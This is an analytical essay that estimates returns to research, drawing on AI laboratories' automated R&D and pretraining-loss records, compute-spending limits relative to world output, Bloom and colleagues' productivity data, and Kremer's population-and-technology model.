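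Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. Final training runs took about a tenth of it at OpenAI in 2024, and a similar share in the open OLMo 3 project. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but the growth of final runs may have slowed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Epoch AI's reviewer had also noticed by early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

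The fastest-growing input is the compute that runs AI systems as researchers and programmers. OpenAI reported that internal coding's share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months. How much this added to research input depends on where the share began. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, and each use of compute counts in proportion to its average share of spending, research input rose about 14% more than total compute did, after subtracting the effect of experiments' smaller share. Ordinary compute growth of 3.3-fold a year adds that much in six weeks. If the share rose from 0.5% to 50%, research input nearly doubled relative to total compute by the same calculation. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems in these roles.

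### Three feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a gain in AI capabilities can lead to a further gain. In the core loop, better models do more of the research, which yields better algorithms and then better models, without needing extra chips. In the second loop, better models bring in revenue or investment, which the company spends on more training compute and data to train a better model with existing algorithms. In the third loop, the company spends the money on compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, who then find better algorithms.

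Progress accelerates if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1. The model can describe a country or a single company. For a company, "output" means its revenue or budget. Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the core loop, with compute held fixed, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the core loop is then the product of three numbers:

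core loop = r × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress)

They set r to 1 because software efficiency triples each year and they assume that research input does too. The last number is about 6.5. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) added 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that an equal improvement in software adds as much. The loop is then stronger than 1 if an extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

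The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded, so the strength of the core loop was about 0.56.

### How far to trust the 9%

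Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if that whole increase counted as a research speed-up, it would come to about 14% per point, just short of the threshold.

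A speed-up of human work also adds less to research than its size suggests, because experiments need compute as well. If labour makes up a third of research input, as OpenAI's budget implied, a fourfold speed-up of labour raises research effort by only about 3% per point, which puts the core loop's strength at 0.19.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. The best guess of Epoch AI's reviewer is that software efficiency is improving tenfold a year. If so, and research input is still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold speed-up came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the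 near future.

They also warn that AI might become much better at narrow tasks with clear scores, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the broader work that customers pay for. The core loop could then accelerate while the two economic loops stayed weak.

### Adding the money

A similarly rough calculation suggests that the economic loops matter about as much as the core loop. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%.

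If a company's compute eventually rises in proportion to its revenue, the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.078 × 6.5, or 0.51, excluding data. If compute also makes up two-thirds of research input and r is 1, the loop through experiments and AI researchers adds two-thirds of that, or 0.34. The totals depend heavily on how much of the revenue growth came from better models.

| Core loop | Better models caused all the revenue growth | Half of it | None of it |
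|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (all research became four times as fast) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.19 (only human work became four times as fast) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.19 |

The last column represents the laboratory with fixed compute. In the first column, even the weaker core loop brings the total to about 1. Nobody knows which column is right, because revenue also grows when existing customers find new uses for the same model or when a company wins business from a rival. Compute also depends only loosely on revenue, since investors fund much of the spending in the hope of later profits. Their optimism can make the economic loops stronger than revenue alone would, but a loss of confidence could break the loops even while the models kept improving.

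### OpenAI's pretraining record

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published a rare series of measurements from inside an AI laboratory. They cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting each next token in text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems about 0.76.

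In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute should have produced the opposite pattern, with loss falling by less each year. Loss has a floor because part of any text is unpredictable, and in the usual scaling laws, a given percentage increase in compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above that floor. Something about OpenAI's pretraining clearly changed in 2026.

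The acceleration need not have been due to r. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of compute almost at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, as Stockfish was after large-scale testing began, and estimating r by dividing its growth rates from that period would greatly overstate it.

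Converting loss into effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) gives this explanation some support. The next table tracks the record for lowest loss from GPT-4o, released in May 2024 with a loss of about 0.90, to the model at 0.76, roughly two and a half years later. It assumes that the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.15, roughly as in the study behind Chinchilla scaling. The floor is unknown, but it must be below 0.68, because OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

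| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Rise in effective compute | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.46 | 6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 18-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 240-fold | 8.9-fold |

If training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown 12- to 15-fold a year. All three averages are lower than that, so on these assumptions the slow years before 2026 are at least as odd as the fast months since. But this comparison is sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 0.1 instead of 0.15, the average in the last row rises to 27-fold a year, well above 12- to 15-fold.

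Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the early figures may not account for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but he doubts this himself.

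### Loss and capability

A model can improve without a lower loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家's account, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scores 137, below o3.

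The 2026 break in loss has no counterpart in the capability indexes. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, an ability that predicting one token at a time does not measure. This hypothesis comes from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

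Anthropic's models show an acceleration on the index. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied the company from the inside and found its models were improving about twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that would matter most for forecasting whether the acceleration can continue.

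The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI researchers caused Anthropic's pace of improvement to double in late 2025. OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, we should expect no second doubling from the same source, whereas a strengthening core loop would keep raising the pace.

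We can't usefully estimate r from either company's record, because both companies publish too little about their software efficiency and research input. We also can't infer the difficulty exponent, β, from a faster pace over a single year, because more effort would produce that whatever the value of β. We would need to see how much more effort the company later needed to keep up the new pace.

### How long spending can outgrow the world economy

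Spending on compute can't grow 2.2-fold a year for long, because the world economy grows by only about 3%. Cunningham and colleagues include this limit, which they call running out of GDP, among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. The time left is

years = log(final share / present share) / log(growth factor of spending / growth factor of the economy)

Spending on AI compute is 0.5% of world output in 2026, assuming round figures of $600 billion a year for the spending and $120 trillion for output.

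| Growth of spending | Years to reach 2% of world output | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Halving or doubling the starting figure for present spending moves the dates in the middle row by only about 11 months. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and factories, so spending a tenth of output on AI compute would be a very large reallocation.

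Revenue may limit growth in compute sooner. Suppose that AI companies together earn $150 billion a year and their revenue triples annually, while spending on compute continues to grow 2.2-fold a year. Revenue would take four and a half years to catch up with spending, and by then each would be about $20 trillion a year, or 15% of world output. Until then, investors or other lines of business would have to cover the difference.

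Customers would pay such sums only if AI were worth more to them. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A gain of that size across the world economy would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, but compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year would exceed $6 trillion by then. Unless the executives are badly underestimating AI, spending will have to grow more slowly.

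Local opposition to data centres can also slow the growth of compute before a lack of money does. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

Once compute spending grew no faster than the economy, compute would still grow by about 53% a year if chips kept improving at their present rate, much slower than 3.3-fold a year. If compute remained two-thirds of research input, r stayed at 1 and the number of researchers stopped growing, software efficiency would eventually improve by about a third each year instead of tripling. AI researchers could raise that figure by getting more work out of each chip. AI could also raise the limit on growth in compute spending by making the economy grow faster, but that feedback would have to pass through the output of the whole economy.

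### Ideas from outside the company

A company's progress also depends on research that it doesn't pay for. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. He argued that firms, cities and nations get most of their new ideas from elsewhere, so a single small team should not expect to pull far ahead on its own.

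AI companies borrow many ideas from one another. Reasoning models spread from OpenAI to its competitors, and if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's recent doubling of pace is partly a delayed benefit of that idea. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and measured a loss of 0.819, which it describes as close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, so ideas may spread more easily between them than between rivals. Chip designers, equipment makers and academic researchers also contribute, but AI laboratories don't include them in their headcounts.

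Suppose that r is 1 for the field as a whole, that every laboratory can use every discovery, and that one laboratory does a tenth of the research. If all the laboratories double their research, each eventually has technology twice as good. If only this laboratory doubles its research, the field's total rises by 10%, and so does the laboratory's technology. An analyst who looked at this laboratory alone in the first case would conclude that its own returns were 1, although nine-tenths of the measured return came from the other laboratories.

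The same borrowing can make r for the field look too low. Suppose one laboratory's research input triples each year, the field's doubles, and technology improves threefold. The laboratory's figures then give an r of 1, and the field's give about 1.6. The higher number better reflects how fast ideas run out, but a laboratory could not count on getting it if no other laboratory automated its research.

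Secrecy weakens Hanson's argument, because a laboratory that keeps its discoveries and best models to itself can pull ahead of competitors that lack them. A large AI workforce would also weaken it. If the laboratory's AI researchers did half of all the research it uses, doubling their number would raise the total by 50% instead of 10%, and the laboratory's progress would depend much more on its own returns than on the field's.

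## The United States economy since the 1930s

An estimate of r for a whole country includes the ideas that its companies borrow from one another, which an estimate for a single company can easily miscount. Bloom and colleagues, whose data on computer chips give an r of about 5, estimated r for the entire United States economy at about 0.32.

### Twenty-three times the research

Here A is total factor productivity, which has grown by about 1.5% a year since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues measured research input using national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. As they had for chips, they divided this investment by the average earnings of male graduates to get the effective number of researchers. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year.

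By the end of the period, total factor productivity was growing a little over half as fast as in the 1930s. It would have been growing 23 times as fast as in the 1930s if research productivity had stayed constant. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

The naive method gives an r of 1.5/4.3, or 0.35. Because growth slowed, Bloom and colleagues use the fall in research productivity, 5.1% a year, instead of the rise in effort. That gives a β of 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, in their 2017 working paper, and the published version has 3.1. With λ = 1, these values give an r of 0.29 and 0.32 respectively. Changing λ has little effect. At λ = 0.75, the working paper's figures give an r of 0.27 instead of 0.29.

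With a β of 3.1, the country needs almost nine times as many researchers to keep the same percentage growth each time productivity doubles. A country that had always done twice as much research would be only about 25% more productive.

Total factor productivity is a questionable measure of technology. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that nobody should use it to measure innovation. It can rise without any invention, for example when workers move from badly run firms to better ones. Bloom and colleagues concede this point, and also that they left out foreign research that benefits American firms. As with chips, uncounted research could make r too high or too low. Bloom and colleagues reply that no reasonable correction would change the basic picture. They seem right about the direction, since effort rose 23-fold and growth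 did not rise, but their reply gives no reason to trust the second decimal place of r.

### Many product lines, each with constant returns

In the late 1990s several economists, including Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, proposed models in which national totals give a misleading picture of research productivity. Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers and 100 products, and each product has a team of ten researchers who can improve it by 1.5% a year indefinitely. If the population, the number of researchers and the number of products all grow 23-fold, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 1.5% a year. An economist who sees only the totals will conclude that research productivity has fallen 23-fold, although each team is as productive as before.

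In such an economy β is 0 within each product line, so r is infinite there. A team that doubled in size would permanently double its product's rate of improvement. The economy as a whole would appear to have strongly diminishing returns, even though no single research programme has them.

Bloom and colleagues first considered the opposite extreme, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. In that case the national totals are the right measure, and they show the 41-fold fall. Constant returns could therefore hold only within product lines, so they looked there. The table gives their working-paper results, except that r in the first row is the published value. Where they counted research both narrowly and broadly, the table shows both results.

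| What improved | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.32 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold | 0.15–0.27 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 2- to 11-fold | 4-fold (narrow count); rose on the broad count | 0.4 (narrow count) |
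| New drugs approved, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Breast cancer survival, 1975–2006 | 6- to 16-fold | 8- to 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold | – |
| Sales of 469 public companies, over three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 0.9 |

The narrow count of crop research includes only the breeding and genetic modification of seeds, while the broad count adds research on herbicides and pesticides. Average yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but they did not grow faster as research increased.

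Medicine has no r in the table because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade, not by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues therefore compared years of life saved with the number of published papers or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but to just over one by 2006. The productivity of cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field may become easier to find for a while before they become harder.

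Some growth models treat each firm, rather than each crop or disease, as a separate product line. If the number of firms working on corn is rising, research per firm could be constant even though total research on corn is rising. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined the accounts of publicly traded companies since 1980. Research productivity fell in most of these companies. It stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year, in fewer than 5% of them.

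The companies' r of 0.9 is much higher than the economy's 0.32, and other measures of company growth give values from about 0.6 to 1.1. But these companies were growing by roughly 10% a year, partly because the sample leaves out any decade in which a company shrank. A company can also increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, which does not raise national productivity. Research productivity still fell 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues included the decades in which companies shrank and counted any growth rate below 1% as 1%.

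This is strong evidence against constant returns within product lines. Research on new products might still have constant returns if the number of people doing it never grew and all the extra researchers went into improving old products. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which a growing population would divide its research this way.

### More patents per dollar

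Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that all of these calculations infer the number of ideas from growth. If something else, such as regulation or weaker competition, slows growth, the slowdown will be wrongly attributed to research. They counted ideas separately, by matching patents to Census Bureau records of American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

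Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. This ratio fell among publicly traded companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied, but these companies' share of patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to about 30%. The ratio also rose for influential or unusually novel patents alone. The marginal return rose too. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s.

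Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and the patent office may change its standards. The ratio of patents to research spending also covers only firms that took part in government research surveys. But the link between patents and growth became stronger, when it should have weakened if patents had simply become more trivial. In the late 1970s, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By the 2010s the difference was 3.7 points.

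These results conflict less with a low r than the title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" suggests. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given *percentage*, and they remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. If a patent in 2015 adds as much to output as one did in 1980, it adds a smaller percentage because output is larger, so it counts as a smaller idea under their definition.

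The equation that Fort and colleagues fit to the data supports a similar conclusion. In it, a firm's patents depend on its own research and on A^(1−β), where A is now the economy's whole stock of ideas. If β were 0, as in Romer's model, patents for a given amount of research should have risen in proportion to that stock. If β were well above 1, they should have fallen. Fort and colleagues ran 18 versions of the analysis and found a clear decline in two, while most of the others showed a flat, rising or mixed trend. A flat trend corresponds to a β of about 1, so the same research effort keeps producing the same number of patents, but these add a steadily smaller percentage to the stock of patents.

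Suppose λ and β are both 1 for patents, so that r is 1. If a 10% larger stock of patents raises productivity by 1.2% to 3.7%, r for productivity is between 0.12 and 0.37, a range that includes Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. This conversion is rough and leaves out what each firm gains from other firms' patents, which might be a large part of the total. Still, it shows that research can produce plenty of patents while having a low r for productivity.

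Fort and colleagues' evidence that something other than research slowed growth casts more doubt on the 0.32 figure. After they allow for each firm's patents, size and age, average growth rises until the early 1990s and then declines. The decline may have occurred because leading firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions whether adding AI researchers would bring back rapid growth if something other than research is limiting it.

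The possible effect on r is limited, however. If other forces caused the whole slowdown in productivity growth since the 1930s, research productivity fell 23-fold instead of 41-fold, and r rises from 0.32 to about 0.38. It would rise much further only if, without these forces, research would have greatly accelerated productivity growth.

### Ideas that rivals make obsolete

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) gives a more specific account of what offset the extra ideas, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The effect of a firm's research on its own productivity rose sharply over that period, but rivals' research also became more effective, so each firm's technology went out of date sooner.

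Suppose a firm's research adds 20% to its stock of useful knowledge each year, while rivals make 15% of the stock obsolete, so the stock grows by 5%. If the firm's research improves enough to add 25%, but rivals now make 20% obsolete, the stock still grows by 5%. If the same happens at every firm that does research, research has become more productive but no firm grows faster.

This could explain how firms earn good returns on research in an economy with a low r, but it is not evidence that the economy's r is higher than 0.32. National productivity figures already reflect the losses from obsolescence. If more research by everyone always brings more obsolescence, firms partly cancel out each other's efforts, as they do when they duplicate work, and r should stay low. But if the rise in obsolescence was a one-off, it depressed growth only while it was happening, and the historical estimate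 is too low for the future. Ando and colleagues attribute the rise to more effective rivals, which suggests that it could continue as long as research keeps improving.

Bloom and colleagues had also suggested that established firms may now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that cuts in publicly funded basic research may have made all other research less productive. If either is true, part of the measured decline came from the kind of research people were doing rather than from a shortage of ideas.

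### Less able researchers, on average

A further challenge is that the average ability of researchers may have fallen as their number grew. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the number of American researchers rose 6-fold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the ablest people go into research first, such an expansion lowers average ability. They estimate that it fell by 49%, mainly because many more people went to university.

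Nobody can observe this ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. Researchers who left for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving are less able than average. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal, as they would if universities and laboratories were drawing on a broader range of people. The data that follow individuals from job to job start only in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends more on the model.

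Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that scientists and engineers from a more recent generation scored lower on an aptitude test than those from an earlier one, while other workers' scores did not show the same decline. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the gap in citations has other possible explanations. For example, new inventors may now have more to learn before they can contribute, which would be a lasting obstacle.

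Unlike ordinary diminishing returns, the effect of lower ability stops once the share of people in research stops rising. Correcting for it therefore raises the long-run r, by a factor of 1.85 according to Ekerdt and Wu. Their own count of researchers since 1960 implies an r of 0.56 before the correction and about 1.0 after it.

Multiplying Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 by the same factor gives 0.59. This is probably too high, because a single halving of ability explains a smaller part of a 41-fold fall than of the smaller fall since 1960. Removing the halving leaves a 21-fold fall and an r of 0.39, or somewhat higher if ability was already declining before 1960.

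Bloom and colleagues thought they had dealt with this problem because they measure research by spending. A less able researcher earns less, so hiring one adds less to the total. Ekerdt and Wu reply that Bloom and colleagues then divide the spending by an average wage, which is also lower if the average graduate has become less able, so the division cancels the adjustment. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in a footnote and report similar results when they divide by national income per person instead. Those results support their conclusion that research productivity fell a long way, but they don't show how much of the fall would end if the research workforce stopped expanding.

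### Why output does not produce more researchers

In the modern United States, very little of the gain from research leads to more research, because most research input is human labour and richer countries do not have more children. In much of the past, however, population followed output.

The research workforce nevertheless grew 6-fold because the labour force grew and a larger share of it went into research. On Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the rising share accounts for nearly half of the increase, measured in doublings. Once that share stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the labour force. If that is 1% a year, productivity growth will eventually fall from its historical 1.5% a year to about 0.3% if r is 0.32, or about 0.6% if r is 0.59. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that their correction adds half a percentage point a year to long-run income growth in Jones's model.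 At that rate, the ratio of the corrected income prediction to the original doubles about every 138 years.

The remaining feedback goes through laboratory equipment and computers, which output can buy. Assume that they make up a tenth of research input and that labour's share of ordinary production is 0.6. Labour is the fixed factor here. A 1% gain in total factor productivity then has the following effects:

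- Output and the stock of equipment eventually rise by 1/0.6, or about 1.67%.
- Research input rises by a tenth of that, or 0.167%, because only the equipment has grown.
- Productivity eventually rises by a further 0.167/3.1, or about 0.05%.

In one line,

loop strength = 0.1 / (3.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.05

The loop would have to be about 19 times stronger than it is now to reach the threshold of 1. The next round adds about 0.003%, and all the rounds together raise an initial gain of 1% to about 1.06%.

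The dispute over r barely changes this result. Raising r to 0.59 gives a loop strength of 0.10, and even Ekerdt and Wu's corrected figure of about 1.0 gives only 0.17. With equipment at a tenth of research input, growth would accelerate only if r reached 6, which is higher than the estimate for computer chips.

The exact value of r would matter much more if all research inputs could be bought with output, as might be the case if AI systems replaced researchers. The loop strength would then be ten times as high, even if people still did the same share of ordinary production. It would be 0.54 with Bloom and colleagues' r, 0.98 with an r of 0.59, and about 1.7 with Ekerdt and Wu's corrected figure.

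## World population before the industrial age

For most of history, higher output did produce more researchers. A larger harvest kept more people alive, and some of them had useful ideas. People were a reproducible input then, as computers are now. Kremer (1993) modelled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested it on estimates of world population going back a million years.

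### More food, more people, more ideas

In Kremer's model, people work a fixed area of land. Leaving out constants, output is

Y = A · P^(1−φ)

Here P is the population and φ is land's share of production. Income per person is A / P^φ, which falls as the population grows because each person has less land. Whenever income rises above a subsistence level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. The population that a technology can support is therefore proportional to A^(1/φ). With Kremer's generous estimate of one-third for land's share, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people at the same income per person.

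Those people are also the research input. In the simplest version of the model, a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, and ideas never get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0). The percentage growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to the size of the population, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

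With other values of λ and β, the model gives

growth rate of P ∝ P^(λ − φβ)

With land as the fixed factor, growth accelerates if λ > φβ, which is the familiar condition r > φ.

Kremer's own figures imply that r is 2, six times the threshold of one-third. He assumed that the exponent in the last equation is 1 and that modern rich countries combine productivity growth of 2% a year with population growth of 1%, which gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. Bloom and colleagues' value for the modern United States, 0.32, is just below the threshold. The two values differ mainly because Kremer counted the whole population as researchers, while Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, which grew much faster. Counting everyone makes more sense for farming societies, which had no separate research sector.

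Land's share is uncertain too. Kremer puts it at about 0.1 if tools and buildings also grow with output, in which case even an r of 0.32 is enough for growth to accelerate. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used the Black Death to measure how strongly English wages depended on population. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. At that rate, a 1% gain in technology supports only 1.4% more people at the same wage, and r would have to exceed 0.7. Because r could be anywhere from 0.32 to 2 and the threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, we cannot tell from theory whether growth should have accelerated.

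### A million years of estimates

Kremer first tested whether the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. If it did, the last column of this table, calculated from his data, should be constant.

| Year | World population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
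| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The column varies only eightfold, while population rose 24,000-fold up to 1960. In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people is associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, with a standard error of 0.03. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped in 1960 or 1980.

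Growth after the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer calculates that this would require a β of about −3, so that each doubling of technology made its growth eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth did not speed up anywhere near that much.

### Regions that lost contact

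The second test uses a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. These regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If people are the source of ideas, those that started with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
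|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and ways of making fire, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculates that this ranking had a 1 in 120 chance of arising at random, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

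Those odds overstate the evidence because they assume that every order would be equally likely if population did not matter. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model fits the ranking better than it fits the densities themselves. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if ideas arrive more than six times as fast as the world population data imply. Kremer suggests that part of the gap comes from poor data. With a higher starting population, and with sub-Saharan Africa treated as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

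### Adding chance

A plague or a late invention affects all later periods, but Kremer's regressions treat each period's shock as a separate error. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model in which shocks carry forward. He fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE and found that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output makes growth about 46% faster. Growth still accelerates, as it does with any exponent above zero, but the pattern is milder than the one Kremer found.

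How much luck matters depends on when the history starts. Almost every simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE takes off. But when Roodman fitted the model to a million years of data, 98% of the histories that began with the earliest humans never took off. He suspects the model is too simple to cover the time both before and after people developed language.

The model also fits some recent periods poorly. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it put the chance of output as high as that of 1820 at roughly one in ten. Since 1960, by contrast, output's position within the model's predicted range has steadily fallen. Projected forward from 2019, the model nevertheless has output becoming infinite, with a median date of 2047. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar projection, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but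 the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

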